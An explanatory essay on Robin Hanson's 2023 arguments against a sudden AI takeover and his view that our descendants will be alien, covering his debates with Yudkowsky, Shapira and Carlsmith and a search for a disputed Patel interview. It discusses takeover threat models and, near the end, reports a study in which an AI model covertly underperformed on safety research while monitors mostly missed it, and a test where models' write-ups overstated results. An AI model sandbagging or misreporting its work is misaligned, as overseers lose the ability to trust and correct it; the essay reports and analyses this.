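# Robin Hanson's 2023 Case on AI Doom and Alien Descendants, and the Unverified "Crazy Alien Futures" Interview

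## What is on record about Hanson, Patel and a 2023 interview

Robin Hanson is an American economist who thinks that a sudden AI takeover is unlikely, that our descendants will seem alien to us in any case, and that some civilisations elsewhere are probably already spreading across space. Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews scientists, historians and heads of AI companies, often for hours. A 2023 interview between the two on these subjects, titled "Crazy Alien Futures", is plausible but unverified. The podcast's *Sitemap* for that year lists no episode with Hanson, and a web search for the title finds no page.

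The missing title would prove little on its own, because Patel evidently renames episodes after release. His October 2023 interview with the historian Sarah Paine has a title about the Second World War and Taiwan in one copy of the feed, and a title about the mistakes of dictators in another. The guest's name is the same in both, so it is better to search for Hanson's name. Play Podcasts' *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a dated copy of the feed on an outside directory, lists twenty episodes for 2023, from Holden Karnofsky on 3 January to Jung Chang on 29 November. Hanson is not among the guests. He is also absent from the podcast app Metacast's listing of Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, which runs from August 2022 to 15 November 2023. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* for 2024 and the one for 2025 should include any 2023 recording released late in those years, but he doesn't appear in either.

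Hanson's own media list also shows no sign of the interview, but its relevant entries stop too early to settle the matter. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, on his university web pages, has twenty-two entries from 2023 under AI risk and five under aliens. No entry under either heading mentions Patel. The list includes some very small outlets, including a UFO site, so a long interview on a popular podcast would be an odd omission. However, the latest of these entries is dated 22 August 2023, and Hanson kept making appearances after that. The Foresight Institute's *Space Panel* (2023), with Hanson as one of four speakers, went online on 29 November.

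An unlisted interview is still possible. Patel could have taken a video down, and then neither the feed nor its copies would show it. The listings have a gap of about a month in the summer of 2022, and none of them reaches 2026. Hanson and Patel could also have talked on stage or on someone else's channel.

The most likely venue for the interview is Manifest 2023, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets (markets where people bet on future events) that the company Manifold held in Berkeley, California, on 22–24 September. *Announcing Manifest 2023 (Sep 22-24 in Berkeley)* (Manifest, Munn and Austin, 2023), posted on 14 August, lists Hanson among the special guests, but not Patel. A later notice, *Last chance get tickets to Manifest 2023* (2023), lists both. Its sample schedule includes an hour-long fireside chat with Hanson but doesn't name the interviewer. Patel may have asked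 the questions, but the notice gives no reason to think it was him rather than someone else, and a handful of web searches found no recording of the session. Manifold's *Robin Hanson* opens with an introduction to a Manifest conference, but the interviewer is the physicist Steve Hsu, who released the recording in August 2024 on a podcast that happens to share the company's name.

Unless a recording surfaces, any remark that Hanson supposedly made to Patel in 2023 about AI or aliens has no source behind it.

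### The 2020 episode, and who the two men are

Patel did interview Hanson in 2020. The Dwarkesh Podcast's page for the episode, *Robin Hanson*, gives the title "The Long View" and a length of one hour, 40 minutes and 29 seconds. Global Player, a British audio service, lists it as the fifth episode of Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, then called The Lunar Society, and dates it to 31 August 2020.

The first fifteen minutes are about the long view. Hanson and Patel then discuss conscious and subconscious intelligence, meditators, and the hidden motives behind ordinary conversation. They spend about eleven minutes on Hanson's idea that dominance explains paternalism and twelve on remote work. The last twenty minutes or so cover advice for a twenty-year-old, "idea futures" (Hanson's early name for prediction markets) and the reform of institutions. Neither AI risk nor aliens is among the thirteen topics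 listed on the page. Either could have come up in passing, most easily in the opening, but an interview from two years before ChatGPT can't show what Hanson argued once the public debate about AI had started.

Hanson is an economist who teaches at George Mason University in Virginia and writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and a doctorate in social science from Caltech, and according to *Existential Hope with Robin Hanson* he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run the copies on computers, then uses fairly standard economics to work out wages, cities and family life in the resulting society. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler, is about the selfish motives people hide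 from themselves. He argues about AI much as he does in *The Age of Em*, by taking a strange premise seriously and asking what ordinary social science would predict.

Patel was young when he began the podcast in 2020. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a guest that November, had recently taught him quantum computing. By 2023 Patel was interviewing Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and he later drew on his interviews for a book, *The Scaling Era*. In April 2023 he released a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will kill everyone. Patel described it as an attempt to find reasons why that might not happen, with Yudkowsky explaining why each one was wrong. He directed impatient listeners to a section, more than an hour long, on why he still thought doom unlikely.

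The closest match to "Crazy Alien Futures" in the podcast's 2023 catalogue is probably the second half of Patel's June interview with the researcher Carl Shulman. Its topics, according to Play Podcasts' copy of the feed, include AI takeover, human and AI colonisers, and whether war in space favours attack or defence. Because of that overlap, Patel's questions to Shulman and Yudkowsky are useful to compare with Hanson's arguments, as long as they are not mistaken for questions to Hanson.

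### Doom, foom and alignment

AI doom is the view that advanced AI is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Foom is a sudden jump in which one AI system improves itself until it outmatches the rest of the world.

In foom, a team builds a system that is good at designing AI, and the system designs a better version of itself. The new version is also a better designer, so each improvement comes sooner than the last. This loop counts as foom only if it runs fast and its gains stay inside one system, where rival firms and the wider economy can't copy them. Yudkowsky's case for doom combines foom with a failure of alignment. If the system's goals are wrong when the loop takes off, he argues, nobody outside will be strong enough to correct them.

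Hanson's position is easy to misread because he doubts foom but still expects machines to run things one day. One of his main reasons for doubting foom, according to the episode notes for Metacast's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), is that firms, which he counts as a kind of superintelligence, improve only slowly. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and that its rulers are unlikely to be much like us. Hanania calls that an alignment problem too. He still finds Hanson much the more optimistic of the two men, because Hanson doesn't guarantee that this will happen within our lifetimes and expects the machines to have something in common with us, at least for a while.

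The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky dates to late 2008, when both wrote for Overcoming Bias and debated foom there in a long series of posts. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that a small project with a few deep insights might build a system that rewrote its own code and went from feeble to unstoppable in weeks or even hours. Hanson argued from economic history that the great accelerations of the past, farming and then industry, came from many innovations that spread from one group to the next. He saw no good reason to expect a single project to pull so far ahead of the rest. Neither persuaded the other, and in 2013 the institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson's view had changed little by September 2019, when Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed him for AI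 Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He told them it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and the resources had other uses in the meantime.

### Hanson's 2023 appearances on AI

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and brought the old quarrel to a much larger audience. In late March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium on further AI training runs, and Patel recorded his interview with him the next day. Hanson replied on other people's programmes. His press list has nine conversations about AI between 30 April and 15 May. One was a podcast with Aaronson, who writes in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that it was Hanson's idea and was meant to sketch possibilities outside Yudkowsky's doom scenario.

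These are the main appearances, with dates from *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* except for the first, which follows Metacast (the press list has it a day later):

- 13 March: "Waiting for the Betterness Explosion", with Richard Hanania on the CSPI Podcast. The subject is foom and why Hanson doubts it.
- 7 April: "A.I. Is Not Going to Kill Us", on the investor Logan Bartlett's show, one day after Patel released the Yudkowsky interview.
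- 17 April: "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong", on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast whose hosts, David Hoffman and Ryan Adams, had already interviewed Yudkowsky.
- 3 to 12 May: a series of "AI Risk Convos" with people who have thought about the danger for years. The researcher Katja Grace came first, on 3 May. William Eden and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz followed on 9 May, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, on 12 May.
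- 10 May: the hour with Aaronson, and on the same date a conversation with Ronny Fernandez on the Mutual Understanding Podcast.
- 12 May: "Should We Pause A.I.?", for the magazine *Reason*, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety research.
- 17 August: an interview with Daniel Faggella on how closely governments should control AI.
- 22 August: "AIs will be our kids, not our killers", an article by Tom Edwards for Tech News.

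Hanson mostly discussed aliens and AI on separate programmes, covering aliens on the Event Horizon podcast on 20 July, for example. The exception is Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die*, whose topic list shows about an hour on AI and then almost half an hour on quiet civilisations and "grabby aliens", Hanson's name for civilisations that expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy. Of the interviews listed, it most closely matches the title "Crazy Alien Futures" and is the best one for hearing how he connects the two subjects.

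The episode also shows why it helps to check Hanson's own words. The blog New Savanna (2023) reproduced the show notes on the day of release, including their lines about humans ending up as the AIs' pets and alien civilisations spreading like cancer. In the Podchaser transcript, one of the hosts says these lines while listing takeaways before the interview begins.

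## Why Hanson thinks a sudden AI takeover is unlikely

Hanson's main objection to the doom story is that too many unusual things have to happen in it. He set them out for the hosts of Bankless in April 2023, roughly in this order:

1. People build an AI system and give it the job of improving itself.
2. It finds a way to do this that beats everything its rivals have, works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working until the system is perhaps ten billion times better.
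3. Its owners don't notice until the system can hide its progress or fight off anyone who tries to stop it.
4. Somewhere along the way it becomes an agent, with plans for its own future, instead of a tool for a particular job.
5. Its goals change until they have nothing to do with what its makers wanted.
6. It becomes stronger than the rest of the world, including all the other AIs, and uses people as raw material.

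Hanson considers each of these somewhat unlikely, though not impossible, and the whole chain very unlikely. When one of the hosts tried to summarize the beginning as an AI that improves itself, Hanson objected that this hid the hard part. Somebody may well ask a system to improve itself, but he doubts that it would find an improvement so large, broad and long-lasting.

### Why he expects improvement to be slow

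Hanson thought a sudden AI takeover improbable even before looking at the detailed arguments for it. He told Hanania in March 2023 that the world economy is huge and has grown fairly steadily, and that a single innovation usually makes a modest difference to one region or industry. The biggest exceptions, the innovations behind the rise of humans, farming and industry, sped up the whole world economy. But foom requires an advance at least as large inside one system that hardly anyone had noticed.

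The history of technology looks similar on a smaller scale. The speed and efficiency of locomotives, for example, rose steadily with an occasional jump. Hanson concludes that most progress consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones, all far smaller than foom requires.

He also explains this with a theory he took from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, that most useful knowledge is specific. The manager of a coal plant needs some thermodynamics, but also has to know where the pipes come in and who works which shift. General discoveries matter more, but they are rare and often come late. Engineers had working steam engines before anyone had thermodynamics to explain them. An AI that was brilliant at abstract thought would still have to learn the details, either from people who already knew them or by trying things out in the world, which is slow.

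"Intelligence" may be a misleading word here. In "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 blog post that Hanania read aloud, Hanson imagined somebody who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at everything, including the theory, and soon rules the world. The joke is that betterness sums up a great many things and nobody can increase it directly. Hanania replied that a human really is smarter than an ant. Hanson accepts that some minds do better across many tasks, but he wants to know what causes this and how a system could change it in itself.

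Hanson's favourite comparison is with firms. Walmart can do far more than any one person, has goals and tries to improve, but it improves slowly and has competitors. Hanania suggested that an AI might think a million times faster than we do. Hanson answered that a firm with 100,000 employees doesn't grow 100,000 times as fast, and that doubling the number of researchers wouldn't necessarily double economic growth.

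Stories of a very fast takeover often rely on nanotechnology, meaning machines that can put every atom where a designer wants it. Hanson thinks such machines are physically possible, but nobody has the first one, which would be needed to make the others. A clever enough AI might build it quickly if calculation alone were enough, but not if it takes years of laboratory work.

### Owners, agents and the law

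The self-improving system begins as one of many AIs of similar strength. Hanson said on Bankless that if its owners notice a problem early, they can use thousands of other AIs against it. He gave Hanania the example of a program that schedules cab rides while secretly planning to take over the world. Its programmers test it and look through its code, so it's hard to see where the plan could be. This argument is stronger for software that people write line by line than for a neural network, which learns its behaviour in training and whose makers can't simply read off its plans.

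Hanson also pointed out that most AI systems in 2023 were tools. A superhuman route planner would probably only be very good at planning routes. He cited his friend Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who has argued that even a very advanced AI economy could consist mostly of narrow systems. This point is weaker now that the leading AI companies sell general models that carry out long tasks as agents. But Hanson also argued that people who build an agent on purpose know they have done so and can watch it more closely.

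Hanson argues that even if there are many AIs and their goals drift away from ours, they would have a reason to leave humans alone if they used the same courts and property rights to settle their own disputes. He asked the Bankless hosts why nobody kills retired people and takes their savings. It would be physically easy, but it would damage the laws that keep the peace among everyone else, who would start to wonder whether they were next. A single AI stronger than everyone else combined would not have this reason for restraint, so Hanson thinks Yudkowsky's AI is dangerous more because it is alone than because its goals are strange. The doom story also rests on the assumption that this giant system has no internal conflicts.

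For the same reason, he told Hanania, someone choosing a country to retire to should care more about whether people there obey the law than whether they share the newcomer's values. He added that economists have long studied how to get an employee or adviser to act in an employer's interest and haven't found that intelligence makes the problem worse; most people would rather hire a smart assistant than a stupid one.

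### What the estimate of under 1% covers

Near the end of their discussion of doom, Hanania asked how likely it was that Yudkowsky was "completely right" and that our heads would explode in the near future. Hanson said less than 1%. Hanania asked whether it was less than 0.1%, but Hanson didn't give another number.

Hanson's 1% estimate covers only a sudden takeover that kills everyone fairly soon. It doesn't cover other ways AIs might kill large numbers of people. It also excludes the eventual rule of artificial minds, which he expects, so it doesn't apply if that counts as doom. When the hosts of Bankless asked him to compare Yudkowsky's scenario with a war between humans and robots, he called the war far more likely, though only one of many ways future conflicts might divide people. He also mentioned theft, revolution and economic displacement as things that could go wrong.

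He was even more confident that it was too early to work on the problem, as he had already said in 2019. He advised saving resources, keeping watch and being ready to act once a dangerous system existed in concrete form. That advice rests partly on his expectation that human-level AI is far off. According to AI Impacts' 2019 notes on his views, it is probably at least a century away. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT was nowhere near human ability and compared the excitement to earlier bursts, which he said had come roughly every thirty years.

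### Yudkowsky's reply, and Patel's own doubts

Yudkowsky gave his best answer to arguments from history in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). Patel had said he would need very strong reasons to expect a future so unlike the present. Yudkowsky replied that what we call normal is a brief flash in a universe 13.8 billion years old. The first thing that copied itself began the change from a world of stable objects to one of living things, and he expects an equally deep change when intelligent things design other intelligent things. If Patel believed in that change, Yudkowsky argued, his scepticism was too broad, because it would rule that change out. Patel called this a really good point but said it left open how and when the change would come.

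The reply is stronger against Patel than against Hanson, who also expects designed minds to take over eventually but doubts that one system could get far ahead of all the others. The origin of life partly supports each side. Life may well have started in one place, as foom would, but its descendants took an immense time to fill the planet and competed with one another throughout.

Two of Yudkowsky's other answers bear more directly on Hanson's case. Patel suggested that a human-level AI would need another billion-dollar training run to improve itself, which should slow its progress. Yudkowsky admitted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was staying near human level for longer than he had imagined. But he argued that AIs will at some point be better than people at building AI, and that foom will definitely have started by then. Patel also thought that people could keep roughly human-level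 systems in check, much as they do with smart people in positions of power. Yudkowsky replied that this might work for a year, and asked what people would do with that year before the next generation arrived. The laws and watchful owners in Hanson's argument have the same problem, because they work best while no system is far ahead.

Towards the end, Patel listed his reasons for still thinking doom unlikely. He distrusted reasoning from first principles that reached wild conclusions. He thought alignment might be easier than it looked, because few people had worked on it and the new models learned from human writing. AI abilities seemed to be growing gradually, so roughly human-level AIs might have time to help align their successors. He gave at least a 10% chance that a model trained on human text would be sympathetic to human motives. He was also bothered that Yudkowsky's theory made no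 testable predictions other than the end of the world.

Patel and Hanson both distrust dramatic forecasts that depart from experience, and both expect gradual progress to leave time for correction. But Patel hoped that AIs would want the right things, while Hanson relies on laws and rivals to restrain AIs that don't. Patel's conclusion was also much weaker than Hanson's. He said he wasn't convinced that doom was more than 50% likely.

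Patel was arguing with Yudkowsky, not Hanson. Yudkowsky brought Hanson up near the end of their discussion of AI. He recalled that in 2008 he had expected single AI systems that could do many different things, while Hanson had expected many systems for different jobs. Patel replied only that this was one debate with one person. Yudkowsky can fairly claim he was right about generality, but a system can be general without being able to rapidly improve itself ("foom").

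### What Shapira asked him

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, put a similar case to Hanson in Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, published in July 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts his probability of doom at about 50%.

Shapira thought Hanson's chain of assumptions was a trick, because almost any forecast looks unlikely once it is cut into enough steps. Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024) lists seven links in the chain. If the links are independent and each has a 50% chance (Shapira's illustration, not a figure from Hanson), the chance of all seven is 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.8%. Shapira offered a similar list of things that would have to go right to prevent foom. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to name some underlying event that made all the links happen together.

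Shapira's candidate, which he spelled out after the debate, is rapid improvement in a system with the wrong goals. If that happens, monitoring has probably failed already. If he is right, and rapid improvement has a 50% chance and each of the other six links a 90% chance once it has happened, the chance of all seven is about 27%. Most of the disagreement is about how likely rapid improvement inside one system is, because if it has only a 1% chance, the total can't be higher than 1%, however closely the other links depend on it.

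Shapira thinks intelligence is a single ability, roughly the power to find actions that achieve a goal, and that it can rise far beyond the human level inside one mind. He pointed out that evolution kept enlarging the human brain until childbirth became dangerous, which suggests that the added size was very useful. Hanson agreed that bigger brains were valuable and that our descendants will be vastly more capable than we are. But he credits human success mainly to culture, the ability to notice what others do and copy the useful parts. He thinks growth depends even more on spreading innovations than on making them.

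After the debate, Shapira thought of a good answer to this. An innovation could spread almost instantly from one part of an enormous AI to another, so Hanson's own theory seems to allow very fast growth within such an AI. The AI would need knowledge from outside, which would slow it down, but it could still get far ahead of everyone else.

They also argued about whether anyone would see foom coming. Shapira asked whether Hanson's methods would have predicted the rise of humans at the time. Hanson thought an observer could have noticed early culture and expected some acceleration, without foreseeing the separate steps. He expects the next acceleration to show up in the same way, over about five years rather than a weekend. Shapira compared this with tigers noticing the Industrial Revolution. They would have had only decades to respond, but genetic evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years.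 Hanson answered that other species couldn't monitor events and coordinate as people can.

That difference is real, but it only helps if people watch the right thing. Hanson's warning sign is a clear rise in the rate at which machines take over jobs, along with the revenue of the companies that supply those machines. An AI company could use its own systems to build better ones well before the effects showed up in the rest of the economy.

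On firms, Shapira replied that Walmart is only mildly superhuman because it consists of people, whereas an advanced AI could make a billion copies of itself, each better than the best human at everything. Hanson said competition restrains powerful firms and would do the same for AIs, provided there were billions of them at similar levels. On law, Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland, and Hanson granted that laws can change suddenly. He wants humans and AIs to share legal, financial and political systems, so that AIs would feel tied to humans and couldn't easily exclude them.

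The argument that law would protect humans is probably the weakest part of Hanson's case. Working people leave retirees alone partly because they expect to retire one day and often have retired parents. AIs would have neither reason. They would still have the reason Hanson gives, which is the fear of damaging rules they need among themselves, but they might learn to write rules that protect AIs and exclude humans.

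### Two tests from 2026

Foom depends on AI systems becoming good at inventing better ways to build AI. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested two models on this directly. Each had to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that it hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew of the method.

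The result counts against the idea that a strong model only needs to be told to improve itself. It is much weaker evidence about what later models will do, because Epoch tested one research problem on a budget that is tiny by the standards of a large AI company. Early failures also don't contradict Yudkowsky. He was sure of foom only from the point where AIs build AI better than people do, though he told Patel it could start sooner.

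AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that human-level AI is a century or more away, and it weakens his advice to wait. It weakens his argument against foom less, because the speed-up so far has come from many systems working alongside many people at several competing companies, which is much closer to his picture of progress than to Yudkowsky's. But part of the feedback loop behind foom, in which AI helps to improve AI, is already happening.

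The evidence is worse for Hanson on whether owners would notice an important change in their own system. He thought it a striking assumption that they would overlook one. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. The problem grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

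But OpenAI linked the poor work to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and didn't report that the model was improving itself or trying to take over anything. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. Its staff found the problem and could measure it by giving the model matched tasks with different stated purposes. A system in the middle of foom would be changing far more than this one. That should make it easier to spot, but its owners would have much less time to look.

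## Why Hanson expects any descendants to be alien to us

Hanson thinks that people who fear AI underestimate how strange the future would be without it. He made this case in "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear", a blog post from spring 2023 that also goes by the title *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. By "descendants" he means whatever minds come after us and inherit from us, biological or artificial. His argument runs roughly as follows:

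1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track the growth of technology and the economy.
3. That growth will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
4. So our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and habits, even without AI.
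5. If this happens soon enough, they will be alive at the same time as us, in conflict with us and more powerful.
6. An AI takeover differs from this mainly in what the descendants are made of, how fast they change, and whether one system changes or a whole world does.
7. Fear of AI is therefore largely fear of the future.

The expected speed-up in economic growth matters most to Hanson's argument. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased three conversations that Hanson recorded that spring with Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Aaronson. Lantz warns readers not to take his version as direct quotation. In it, Hanson tells Mowshowitz that the world economy doubles about every 15 years. A few centuries ago, doubling took about 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it took about 250,000. At fifty times today's rate, the economy would double in under four months,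 and ten doublings would take three years instead of 150.

Values might not change as fast as the economy grows. Children would still need about twenty years to grow up, and adults rarely change their basic convictions. It's also hard to see what could make the economy grow so fast except AI or something close to it, such as the brain copies in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Aaronson told Hanson he had trouble imagining a world where technology kept advancing but never towards AI. So Hanson's comparison future "without AI" may not contain many ordinary humans either.

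Hanson accounts for the extra danger of a lone AI in his list of differences, but a commenter on the post noted that the list doesn't highlight everybody dying, the difference that worries people most.

The conclusion about fear needs separate evidence, because a strange human future doesn't show why people are afraid of AI. Some of Hanson's evidence is historical. He argues that fifty years ago the public thought it could see a nuclear-powered future clearly and in effect voted against it, and that something similar happened more recently with genetic engineering. He thinks progress has depended partly on people not knowing what was coming, and that ChatGPT let them see too much. He also asked his Twitter followers, who mostly said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans because the humans would still share much more of what we value. Hanson complained that they couldn't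 explain why.

### How far human values can move

Grace tried to explain why. In Lantz's paraphrase, she says that the values people hold as a means to something else change a lot, but that a core, such as wanting to be happy, hardly changes. She also suggests that biology limits what humans can value, whereas an AI could value anything. Hanson thinks the main lesson of anthropology is how plastic humans are. He replies that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do, and that values about family, work, gender and religion have all changed.

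He also doubts that anyone can say what the core is. People may want profits so that others will like them, or want others to like them so that they can make profits, and usually they can't tell which. A fan of hip hop might accept the loss of one song if the genre survived, the loss of the genre if music survived, or even the loss of music if people still enjoyed something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value.

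Grace's clearest example is conscious experience. She would think a future world had lost what she cares about if nothing happened in it except that a number in a ledger went up. Hanson suggests that customers who want their AIs to have experiences will pay more for them, perhaps 5% more for a cook or a chauffeur. Grace suspects that some customers would prefer a servant with no experiences.

Hanson makes the stronger case about how much values have changed, but Grace's argument only requires that human values have some limit that AI values lack. The variety of cultures that anthropologists have studied can't show what a very different kind of mind would value, because all of them consisted of people with much the same brains, brought up by other people. Hanson's strongest answer is in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his 2023 summary of fourteen conversations about AI. Biology can limit human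 values only as long as people don't alter it, and he points out that genetic engineering and mind-reading would give humans new ways to change too.

Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that most people from ancient Egypt or Greece would get over the shock of our world and approve of much of it, including the end of slavery. He would even be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson responds with a list of things the ancients would hate, including our neglect of their gods, our disrespect for our elders and our promiscuity. He adds that argument seldom changes anyone's values, and that people instead go along with changes in the world.

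### From predicting change to accepting it

Hanson's fullest answer to whether people should accept such change, or treat AIs as heirs, is in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in August 2023. He defines "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture instead of DNA. People are now giving AIs tendencies such as laughter, love, law and democracy because they want AIs that can share our world. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these tendencies on. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that anyone who fights them is making an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants.

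Hanson compares this to keeping everyone on Earth so that people living in space can never outnumber those at home. The people in space would be descendants of people on Earth, so stopping them wouldn't help anyone's lineage. He told Mowshowitz that loyalty to a family or a region can spread a person's genes or habits, but loyalty to one generation against all later ones can't. He thinks loyalty to humans against AIs is the same kind of mistake.

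This doesn't follow from the prediction that values will change, because people can expect a change and still regret it, or try to slow or steer it. What natural selection favours is also a poor guide to what anyone should want, and Aaronson told Hanson that we have to decide which loyalties are right by moral reasoning, not evolution. Even on evolutionary grounds, the argument works only if AIs carry a lot of what we are, and calling them descendants doesn't show that they do.

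Hanson's prediction makes this harder to rely on, because if values can drift almost anywhere, the love and laughter that people give to early AIs may not last. He answers that many human traits have a function, so some version of them should survive, and that others persist because early choices get locked in, as with the location of cities. He expects our AIs to be as different from an alien civilisation's AIs as we are from the biological aliens who built them. But having a human origin would not make our AIs good by our standards.

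Hanson's practical arguments are better. Controlling the values of all future minds would take some form of world government, which he considers very dangerous. The controllers might also choose badly, and he asks Grace to imagine that people in 1960 had fixed what every future computer could be like. He also thinks it's only fair to let our descendants choose what to become, since we choose for ourselves. These are good reasons not to freeze today's values, but they don't show that any particular AI deserves to take over. When Mowshowitz asks how bad the AIs would have to be before Hanson wished nobody had built them, Hanson says he finds such judgements very hard, though he would be disappointed if they filled the universe with something uniform.

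### Are worriers "othering" AIs?

Hanson concludes that the best single explanation for disagreement about AI risk is that some people "other" the AIs more. He compares them to people who strongly favour their own race or gender, who tend to think badly of outsiders and believe that each group has a fixed essence. He writes that those most worried about AI expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at uniting against us, and expect human values to change slowly around a stable core. He thinks this combination of beliefs would be hard to explain without partiality. He adds that being on the autistic spectrum may make him more tolerant of strange minds.

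A simpler explanation is that anyone who concludes AIs will probably be selfish and deceptive has good reason to side with humans. Hanson himself says cause and effect can run in both directions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined Hanson's charge of prejudice in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". As he reconstructs it, worriers fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, seize power, and create a future with no value. Hanson denies that AIs are any worse than future humans in these ways, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice. Carlsmith replies that the charge depends on that denial, since worriers such as Yudkowsky don't object to minds made of silicon and generally care whether digital minds suffer. He adds that some differences do justify fear, and that it isn't bigoted to try to stop someone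 who likes murder and is about to get a lot of power.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for the claim that AI values will be close to ours. Hanson expects companies to build AIs for jobs that humans do now, and therefore to make them think and act roughly like humans. But an AI that does an accountant's job well shows only that it can behave like an accountant, not how it would behave with much more power. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power.

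Carlsmith takes Hanson's claim about future humans more seriously, but draws the opposite lesson from it. He argues that if human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants built a world that was worthless to us, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason for more control. This needn't mean fixing today's opinions forever or brainwashing anybody. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and you divert it towards a button that will create another, you haven't brainwashed the person who never existed.

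Hanson likes to ask whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. Future beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks, after careful thought, would be glad they had left us alone. If Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery was wrong, it was good by his own standards that he didn't stop people from abolishing it. But Hanson can't easily use this defence, since he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He seems to be left saying that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should still follow their example by not forcing our values on our descendants.

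This is the best objection to Hanson's acceptance of value change, and it holds even if his prediction is right, but it doesn't settle how much control would be wise. Carlsmith is uncomfortable about controlling the values of future people, and credits Hanson with noticing a real problem.

Lantz is more sympathetic. He finds Hanson's view of AI fears as part of a wider fear of change "extremely compelling", and calls him "our Nietzsche". But he thinks someone worried about AI could answer that the danger is catastrophe rather than gradual change. Some values may trap a civilisation permanently, and people have reason to avoid those whatever future they want. Lantz points out that Hanson also fears a trap, a world government that stops all change.

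### What Patel asked about successors

Patel put some of these questions to Paul Christiano and Carlsmith. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, from October 2023, he asked whether we would want "gods who are enslaved forever". Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had earlier led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, wanted to separate building very capable AI, which companies might do within years, from choosing a successor to humanity, which people would want to think about over generations. Patel said he found it hard to imagine that AIs would still be our slaves in 100 years, and asked what arrangement would make Christiano happy to hand over. Christiano doubted that 100 years would be long enough for him to accept any plan that threw humans away and started again with machines.

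Patel also worried about the control itself, because reading minds and precisely modifying them would be "beyond totalitarian" if anyone did it to humans. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that people would eventually build AIs whose mistreatment would be a very serious matter. He said that a company that suspected its systems were like people and would want to rebel should mostly stop building them rather than look for better ways to control them.

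Christiano likes people today more than those of 500 years ago, and wants that gradual improvement to continue. This partly answers Hanson's point about fairness, because if descendants should be free to choose what they become, so should the next few human generations, and an early handover to AI could take that choice away.

Patel moved closer to Hanson's prediction in the August 2024 interview *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*. He took it as "baked in" that biological humans would eventually stop driving history, and asked what future Carlsmith would be happy with. Carlsmith hoped for slow, decentralised growth, and expected even that to produce something quite different from biological humans. Patel then asked whether alignment was meant to prevent a future full of torture or to ensure that our recognisable descendants controlled the galaxy. Carlsmith said lineage mattered to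 him because human civilisation may carry a seed of goodness that wouldn't grow again if we died out.

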